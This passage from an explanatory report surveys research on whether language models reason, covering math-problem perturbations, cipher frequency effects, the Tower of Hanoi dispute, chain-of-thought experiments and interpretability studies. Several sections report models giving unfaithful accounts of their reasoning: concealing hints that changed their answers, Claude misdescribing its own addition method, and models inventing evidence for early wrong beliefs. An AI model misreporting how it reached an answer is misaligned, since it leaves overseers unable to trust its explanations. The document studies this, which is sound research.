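| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

New names and numbers made no real difference to GPT-4o's score but lowered the smaller models' scores by several points. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which could mean that some models' training data included the originals. But a score on 100 questions is imprecise, with a standard error of about 3 points for a model that gets 87 right. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the significance test in "GSM-Symbolic" ignored this uncertainty. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not statistically significant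 on Ivanova's assumptions.

Extra conditions had a larger effect. In one basic problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The harder version adds a rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the same call costs $18. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than half on problems like this. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign of pattern matching, but people also make more mistakes on longer problems. o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did as well on the harder versions as on the basic ones.

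The irrelevant clauses produced the most striking failures. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Some of these mistakes are understandable. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3 "if we plan to donate" some of them. The answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. People usually mention facts because they matter, so a student might also assume that the donation did. o1-preview's answer about Liam, who buys $291 of school supplies, is harder to excuse. The question asks what he should pay now and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took off 10% and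 answered $261.90.

Some models barely improved when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, though others improved a lot. This is good evidence that many 2024 models lacked a reliable method for these problems, even though they scored well on the originals. The weakness was already shrinking. GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on questions with an irrelevant clause than on the original questions, while o1-preview scored 19 points lower.

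The newest model in the study was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so the scores are not evidence about the leading models of 2026. However, the 2026 models that Wu and colleagues tested had a related weakness, as distracting numbers also misled them.

### Common and rare versions of one task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models, because they learn by predicting text, would do better on tasks that are common on the web and on tasks whose correct answer is a probable piece of text. They expected this even on tasks like arithmetic, where probability is irrelevant to the right answer.

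The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence had a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

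Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that ciphers are useful because they separate how hard a task is from how common it is. Counting back 12 letters takes one step fewer than counting back 13, so a system that worked letter by letter should find the 12-letter cipher slightly easier, even though it is rarer.

GPT-4 showed similar differences on other tasks:

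| Task | Common version or probable answer | Rare version or improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin, using a common or rare set of rules | 42% | 23% |
| Reversing a list of words to give a probable or improbable sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a cipher to give a probable or improbable sentence | 51% | 13% |

Even 13% is far above chance, because a guess would almost never reproduce an improbable sentence exactly. This suggests that GPT-4 does have a procedure for decoding, but that it decodes imperfectly and then leans towards probable text. Suppose its decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by 4 to 1. If both words are equally common in that position, it should give the right word a probability of 80%. If the wrong word is 20 times as common, the odds become 4 to 20, and the right word's probability falls to 17%. People reading bad handwriting also lean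 towards probable words, which usually helps them.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview and found that the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For instance, the model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy. The difference returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse alphabetical order.

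o1-preview was still much less accurate when the answer was improbable. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more tokens before giving an improbable answer. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces the effects of text prediction but may not remove them. That seems right for o1-preview, and the results fit a model that has learned a procedure but does not always apply it correctly.

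### The Tower of Hanoi and the reported collapse

In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers who wrote "GSM-Symbolic" published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a test using four puzzles that could be made longer without changing their rules. The Tower of Hanoi became the best known of the four. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

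A short procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They also compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that did not write out long reasoning. On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds failed almost every time.

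The reasoning models began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Telling them the procedure did not help, which is the most troubling result for claims that they reason. Following a solution should be easier than finding one, yet the models failed at about the same number of disks in both cases.

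The length of the solution also did not explain which puzzles Claude failed. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web. River Crossing also requires more search, because a player has to choose between several possible crossings, while the standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

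### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that listing one move takes about ten tokens. A solution for fifteen disks therefore takes over 320,000 tokens, about five times the 64,000-token limit Shojaee and colleagues set. He also quoted a model that wrote part of a solution and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

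Lawsen's strongest objection was that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people had no solution. The test still counted every attempt at them as a failure.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for fifteen disks, and they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He acknowledges that the experiment was small. It is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook example that a model could have memorised. But it does show that a model can represent the complete solution in a short form even when it can't list every move.

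Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper to drop Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended their main finding by looking at where the first mistake occurred. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255. The entire solution would take only about 2,550 tokens, so the output limit cannot explain that failure. Lawsen notes that most models failed well before the theoretical limit and suggests that they stopped early by choice, but this does not explain an illegal move.

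Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

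On River Crossing, however, the same researchers overturned the original result. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger boat allows a simple repeating pattern in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. This solution takes almost 200 moves but very little search. A model that executes it correctly is applying a procedure reliably, which critics had said these models could not do. The small puzzles with few legal options are a better test of planning.

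### Accumulated errors or a missing procedure

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute sudden collapses in accuracy on long, repetitive tasks, such as addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, to an accumulation of small errors. At each step, a model has to pick out the few relevant tokens from a long text full of similar ones. In their account, small errors in how it weighs those tokens add up as the text gets longer, and once the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. A sudden collapse therefore may not mean that the model has run out of memorised solutions.

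Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, *r*, reflects the amount of noise per token, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even this smooth curve produces an abrupt fall. If *r* is 1/255² and *c* is the number of moves, the results are:

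| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | almost 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 98% |
| 8 | 255 | 63% |
| 9 | 511 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, even on tasks where the prompt explained the procedure, but it failed completely in one case. The simpler assumption behind LeCun's argument, that every token has the same independent risk of error, did not fit well. A good fit does not prove that noise is the cause, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of decline. But the fit does show that a collapse in accuracy is not by itself evidence that a model has no procedure.

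Apple found that Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. The length of the text alone does not easily explain why the mistake came earlier in the larger puzzle. The format used in *LEAD* (2026) could help identify the cause. It gives the model the strategy and requires it to write the new position after every move, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in keeping track of the disks.

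*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted a language model separately for each move, discarded responses that showed signs of trouble, and repeated the prompt until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

Voting of this kind can reduce errors very quickly. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer then reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

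1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes gives about one error in a million moves, and the system would complete the puzzle about a third of the time. A lead of four votes would raise that to about 99%. Voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

The system's success shows that language models can carry out the individual steps of a very long procedure. People decided how to divide the task and ordinary software kept it on course, so the result does not show that a model can manage the procedure alone. It is good evidence that language models are a basis for general intelligence when combined with other tools, but weaker evidence about the reasoning of a single model.

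All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. His claim is plausible, since newer models complete much longer tasks of other kinds, but he works for the company that makes GPT-5.5, and the article gives no supporting data. No one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model.

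### Why writing steps adds computing power

The Apple tests mainly measured whether models reached the right answer. Other researchers have changed or removed the steps that models write, to find out what those steps contribute. Writing can improve a transformer's answers in two ways, and the distinction helps in interpreting these experiments.

Because a model reads back what it has written, it can carry out more steps in a row than its network has layers. Suppose a model with 100 layers must start with a number, then multiply and add 1,000 times, using different numbers each time. It cannot do all these steps one after another in a single pass through its layers, which produces one token. But if it writes down each intermediate result, that result enters the first layer again, and each pass needs only one multiplication and one addition. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie,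 2026) cites a mathematical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer can solve a larger class of problems with a chain of thought than without one.

Extra tokens can also help when their content is meaningless. Each token gives the network another position at which to compute, and later tokens can use the results. For example, a model could check whether any three numbers in a list add up to ten by testing different combinations at different positions at the same time, even if the text at every position is just a dot.

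However, a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. Dots can therefore help with a problem that splits into many small parts, but not with one that needs a longer sequence of steps in which each depends on the last. Meaningful text can help with both kinds of problem. Since dots can help, a model could also improve by writing a chain of thought even if the words had little to do with how it reached the answer.

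### Changing the chain of thought

A 2024 experiment at New York University confirmed that strings of dots can work in place of a readable chain of thought. Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". According to Kempt and Lavie, the model needed either the dots or a chain of thought to do the task.

In 2025, Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced the correct reasoning in a model's training examples with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. They also found that a model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right answer. These results suggest that a model doesn't have to follow the steps it writes to get the answer. But the experiments covered only one kind of task, and the training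 rewarded the model for matching the text whether or not it made sense. Training on nonsense may teach a model to ignore it, so a model trained on useful steps may still learn to use them.

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined leading open models without retraining them. They found that 30% to 60% of the models' steps on mathematics problems had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Removing half the steps barely lowered performance.

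Many of the steps had little effect, but between 40% and 70% had more than a minimal one. A step can also matter even if deleting it changes nothing. If a model does the same calculation twice, deleting either copy may not affect the answer, although deleting both would ruin it. People's written work also contains repetition and checking, which doesn't make the rest of it useless.

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that the hints often changed the models' answers, but the models frequently did not mention them in their reasoning. For example, a model that would have chosen B might choose C after seeing a hint, then justify C with a paragraph about the chemistry that doesn't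 mention the hint.

Common training methods do little to prevent this. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that DeepSeek's training rewarded correct final answers. An answer therefore earned the same reward whether the steps before it were valid, irrelevant or false. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful reasoning.

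A system that reasons can still give an unfaithful explanation of how it reached an answer. People often explain their own decisions incorrectly, and a mathematician may write a proof that bears no resemblance to how she found it. But unfaithfulness makes the chain of thought much less useful as evidence, because a reader can't assume that the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote, whether those steps are sensible or flawed.

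### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's theory that reasoning models do approximate retrieval would explain many of these results. A model's training text contains a huge number of questions, solutions and worked steps. He thinks that a model given a new problem produces text that resembles the solutions to similar problems. In his view, the steps it writes out help because they add text to its context that makes a good answer more probable. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter.

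This theory explains the experiments with wrong or irrelevant steps well. It also predicts the frequency effects in "Embers of Autoregression", since common problems have more close matches. Kambhampati says that Apple's work on the Tower of Hanoi found the limit of the models' "inference horizon", which is how far their training lets them follow steps. Newer models have a longer horizon because they have learned from more examples and better rewards. He thinks most of them have probably still not learned the underlying algorithm.

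Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues gave reasoning models visual puzzles that require the solver to find an abstract rule, and found that the models often succeeded by using surface-level shortcuts. For example, if the correct object in a set of puzzles always happened to be the largest number in a list, a model could pick it without noticing the intended rule about shape. This method would fail on puzzles where that coincidence didn't hold. Mitchell accepts that writing out reasoning makes models more accurate, but she thinks people can rely on a right answer only if the model reached it for the right reason.

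The main weakness of the approximate retrieval theory is its vagueness about how approximate the retrieval can be. Even the new proofs of 2026 could count as many small retrieved pieces combined in a new way. The theory needs a stated limit on what retrieval can do, because without one no result could count against it.

A suitable test would use a newly invented procedure unlike anything in the training text. If a model learned the rules from the prompt, followed them correctly for thousands of steps and did as well as it does on an equally hard familiar procedure, approximate retrieval would be a poor explanation of its success. The models of early 2025 failed Apple's tests even when given the procedure. Kambhampati's theory would be much weaker if newer models passed a test of this kind.

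### Whether simulated reasoning counts as reasoning

Kempt and Lavie accept much of what the critics say about how the models work but reject the conclusion that they don't reason. Kempt is a philosopher of technology in Aachen and Lavie is a language technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity.
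2. A system can have this ability as a form of behaviour, without understanding the concepts it uses.
3. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, then use what they have written to test ideas and correct mistakes.
4. This process solves problems and produces new information.
5. So simulated reasoning is a real form of reasoning, though it is only part of what people do.

They support the second premise by pointing out that children learn to reason partly by copying others, and that adults use many methods without knowing why they work. Someone can divide fractions correctly by flipping the second one and multiplying, without being able to justify the rule. Imitation can also produce the real thing in some cases, as when a simulated multiplication gives the actual product.

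Critics can challenge the first premise because "intellectual capacity" leaves open the point they dispute. If it just means producing correct results, a look-up table would qualify. If it requires understanding, the second premise contradicts the first. Kempt and Lavie could avoid this problem by relying more on the third premise. A system that tests an idea, finds a mistake and changes its answer as a result does something a look-up table does not.

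Experiments can test that premise, and some results already count against it. A model that does equally well with dots is not solving that problem by imitating human thought. Kempt and Lavie themselves cite the experiment with dots and say it makes non-human computation more likely. They also accept that simulated reasoning is brittle and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

More recent evidence suggests that models are often poor at correcting themselves. *TuringSpace* (2026), a November study of interactive visual puzzles, analysed the reasoning of open models that write especially long chains of thought. In 68% of the attempts, a wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, when the median attempt had used only 18% of its reasoning tokens. The models then often invented evidence for the belief, in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter.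 Text that looks like checking can therefore be a defence of the first guess. The figures do not prove that thinking longer makes a model less careful, because harder puzzles may have caused both the longer reasoning and the inventions. Shojaee and colleagues had also seen Claude fixate on early wrong answers.

Such failures limit how well models reason, but people also defend their first guesses. Kempt and Lavie's argument would suffer more if the models' apparent corrections never had any effect. Researchers could test this by taking a new problem that requires many dependent steps, letting a model solve half of it, and then changing one correct intermediate result to a wrong one. If the model uses its written steps, it should either notice the mistake or reach the different answer that follows from it. If it gave the original answer without acknowledging the change, and did so on most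 problems of this kind, its written steps would not be influencing its answers in the way simulated reasoning requires.

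## What has been found inside the models

A network that has memorised a table of sums can give the same answers as one that adds, and the steps a model writes out do not reliably show which it is doing. Examining its internal calculations could show this, because they must differ somewhere between the two networks. Anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number it computes, but must then work out what the numbers represent.

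### Reading and changing internal values

For each token, every layer of a transformer produces a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use. Researchers often find out what a vector contains by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict some fact from it. For example, to test whether a chess-playing network keeps track of whose turn it is, they could record its vectors at many points in many games and train a probe to predict whose turn it is from each vector. If the probe is also right about new games, the vectors contain that information.

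A powerful probe may compute the fact on its own, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on an untrained network. Even if the first probe is more accurate, the network might carry the information without using it. To check, researchers change the vector and let the network continue. If they alter only the part that encodes whose turn it is, and the network starts producing moves for the other player, it was using that part. They can also copy values from the network's run on one prompt into its run on another (patching) or switch off a component (ablation).

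Changing a model's internal values gives better evidence than reading them, but only about the cases researchers test. Both methods require access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models like GPT-6 Astra. Most of the findings below come from small networks that researchers trained for these studies, and the rest come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

### Othello-GPT

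In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly give the state of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the name of each square that a player chose, without the board, the rules or the players' colours. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They then trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

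Their best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 25% when applied to an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, got at least 20% wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that these linear probes did poorly because they looked for black and white discs, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes can recover the board in that form, which is also the form a player needs to find legal moves.

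Li and colleagues also changed the colour of one disc in the network's internal board and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had no effect. The method worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, where memorised games would not help. This is very good evidence that the network calculates legal moves from a representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

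Othello is a favourable case, since its rules are simple and the network was trained on millions of varied games. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games, and 5% of its moves were illegal.

### Turning words into variables

A system that follows a general rule needs something like a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama 3 70B, using patterns of random words. Here is a simple example:

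"cat tree cat, lamp river lamp, spoon cloud …"

The next word should be "spoon", because each group has the pattern A-B-A. The words have nothing to do with one another, so common phrases are no help. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used patterns like this with seven-month-old babies in 1999 to argue that people process symbols. Llama completed 95% of the patterns correctly. According to Yang and colleagues, its attention heads do this in three steps:

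1. In the early layers, some heads match the third word in each group with an earlier copy of it. For "lamp" the copy is in first position, and the heads pass on that position instead of the word. "Cat" and "lamp" thus get the same label, A.
2. In the middle layers, other heads collect the labels of the words that ended the earlier groups. Both labels are A, so these heads predict that A comes next.
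3. In the later layers, a third set of heads finds the word that has the role of A in the unfinished group and retrieves "spoon".

To test the first step, the researchers compared prompts containing groups like "cat tree cat" and "tree cat cat". Both groups end in "cat", but in the second it repeats the middle word. Copying the early heads' values from the second kind of prompt into the first pushed the model's answer from "spoon" towards "cloud". Since the final word was the same in both groups, the copied values must have carried its role. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers did so only when hardly any were left.

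The labels retain traces of the particular words, so the mechanism is not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why believable content affects models' logic, though they did not test the idea. Their task is far simpler than most reasoning, and they used only 20 prompts for the patching experiments.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when such labels develop. They swapped the labels for A and B inside each network and measured how often its answer switched to the one required by the other rule. They did this when each network first reached 95% accuracy:

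| Words in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

Networks with the same accuracy could be using very different methods. A network trained on examples with little variety could rely on statistics about particular words. Li and Webb trained a network on a small vocabulary in which each word appeared only as A or only as B, and it failed when they reversed the roles. Some networks trained on small vocabularies did develop the labels, but long after they had learned to give the right answers.

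The design of the network mattered much less. Even simple networks without attention heads developed similar labels. The small transformers applied the rule to new words differently from Llama, so finding a mechanism in one model does not show that another uses the same one.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

A network that processes language must also represent how words fit together. Suppose a network encoded "cats" as (1, 2) and "dogs" as (3, 1), and represented a sentence by adding up the codes for its words. If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would both be (4, 3).

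In 1987, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation. Each word gets a vector, and so does each role, such as subject or object. To combine a word with its role, one multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a grid. Adding the grids gives a representation of the whole sentence. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the two sentences are now different:

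| Sentence | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn something equivalent without anyone building it in. Smolensky was one of the researchers. They approximated each network's vectors with the equation

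vector = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for an element, *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. *W* and *b* convert the grid into the network's own format. The researchers then replaced the network's vectors with the equation's and checked whether it still gave the right answer.

Their most detailed test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in four domains:

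| Domain | Task | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Over 96% |
| Logic | Choose the first listed conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Computer code | Predict the output of a short Python program | Over 96% |
| Language | Make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question | 94% for passives, over 96% for the others |

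Replacing the vectors for the problem at every layer reduced the model's average accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The equation is quite restrictive, whereas a sufficiently flexible one could fit almost anything. In tests on small networks that rearranged lists of letters, a version with 729 possible roles did worse than one with 21 better-chosen roles.

The researchers could also edit part of a vector. When they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the model answered −34 instead of −14. When they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to the subject, the model treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time.

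In another test, the researchers fitted the equation without certain combinations of word and role, and it still predicted how the network would represent many of them. These predictions would fail if the network stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items.

These results show that GPT-OSS represents simple problems in an organised way and uses this organisation. They do not show how the model builds the representation or how it uses it to reach the answer. The researchers also had to choose the possible roles in advance, which is practical for short expressions and sentences made from templates but much harder for ordinary prose. A successful equation may also contain distinctions that the network does not make.

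McCoy and colleagues also point out that if networks represent words and roles separately, they should easily handle a familiar word in a new role, but other researchers have often found that they don't. For example, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" was always the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for the kinds of combination in its training data.

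### Adding without the school method

The equation did not clearly succeed with missing combinations in arithmetic. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models do arithmetic by a less orderly mechanism, a "bag of heuristics" made up of many partial rules. Each rule responds to some pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers more probable.

A model might answer 93 + 65 by combining several simple rules. One rule might favour answers between 150 and 165, another even answers, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. None of these rules performs addition, but 158 is the only number that satisfies all three. A model that works this way can be very accurate on numbers like those in its training data and then fail on longer ones, because it may not have enough rules to cover them.

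In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a trace of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means it must be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it instead described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

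Claude described its own calculation incorrectly, probably because its training text contains many descriptions of the school method. This is further evidence that a model's account of its reasoning can be unreliable. But the error does not show that Claude was only imitating addition, because combining an estimate with an exact last digit is a legitimate method that works even for sums that were not in its training text.

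### Good directions from an incoherent map

Success at a task can also give a misleading impression of what a network represents. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of Connect Four played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

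They then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. The first found the shortest route between 97% of new pairs of places. Probes could recover the current intersection from either network's vectors more than 90% of the time.

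Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks were consistent. Two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same onward routes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 on this test and the random-route network 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the random-route network's directions, it included streets that pointed the wrong way and streets that would have had to pass above others. They added random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate and got a much more accurate map, so random mistakes could not explain the flawed one.

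The differences became important when the researchers forced the networks to take random detours. The table gives the share of trips in which each network still produced a valid route:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the first network, which was trained on them, had no examples of recovering from one. The second network, trained on random routes, had many examples and performed well after wrong turns despite its incoherent map. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Both results fit Li and Webb's finding that varied training data helps a network learn general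 structure, although the networks trained on random data also had far more of it.

These networks were trained only on routes or games. Vafa and colleagues also gave general language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 for consistency. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true. These tests predate reasoning models, so newer models may be more consistent.

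### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. The force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, reasoning that this would be easy for a network that had learned Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force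 depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, neighbouring tokens are as unrelated as distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It had learned this only roughly, which made distances and forces hard to calculate.

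Liu and colleagues also used ordinary numerical coordinates in a simpler simulation and varied how many earlier positions the network received. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less accurately. With only two, it could recover the force almost exactly and the ellipse less accurately. The same basic design could therefore produce either a Keplerian or a Newtonian network.

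The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions. For one planet orbiting a fixed sun, an ellipse is exactly right, and fitting it to many positions reduces the effect of small errors. Training that rewards only accurate predictions of such orbits does not favor Newton's law. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes prediction alone will uncover the laws of nature. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they did not establish that either network used the quantities the probes detected.

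### The dispute over symbols

These experiments bear on an argument older than language models. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind combines symbols by rules, because both sentences have the same parts and structure. A neural network, however, might learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could match human thought only by implementing a symbol system.

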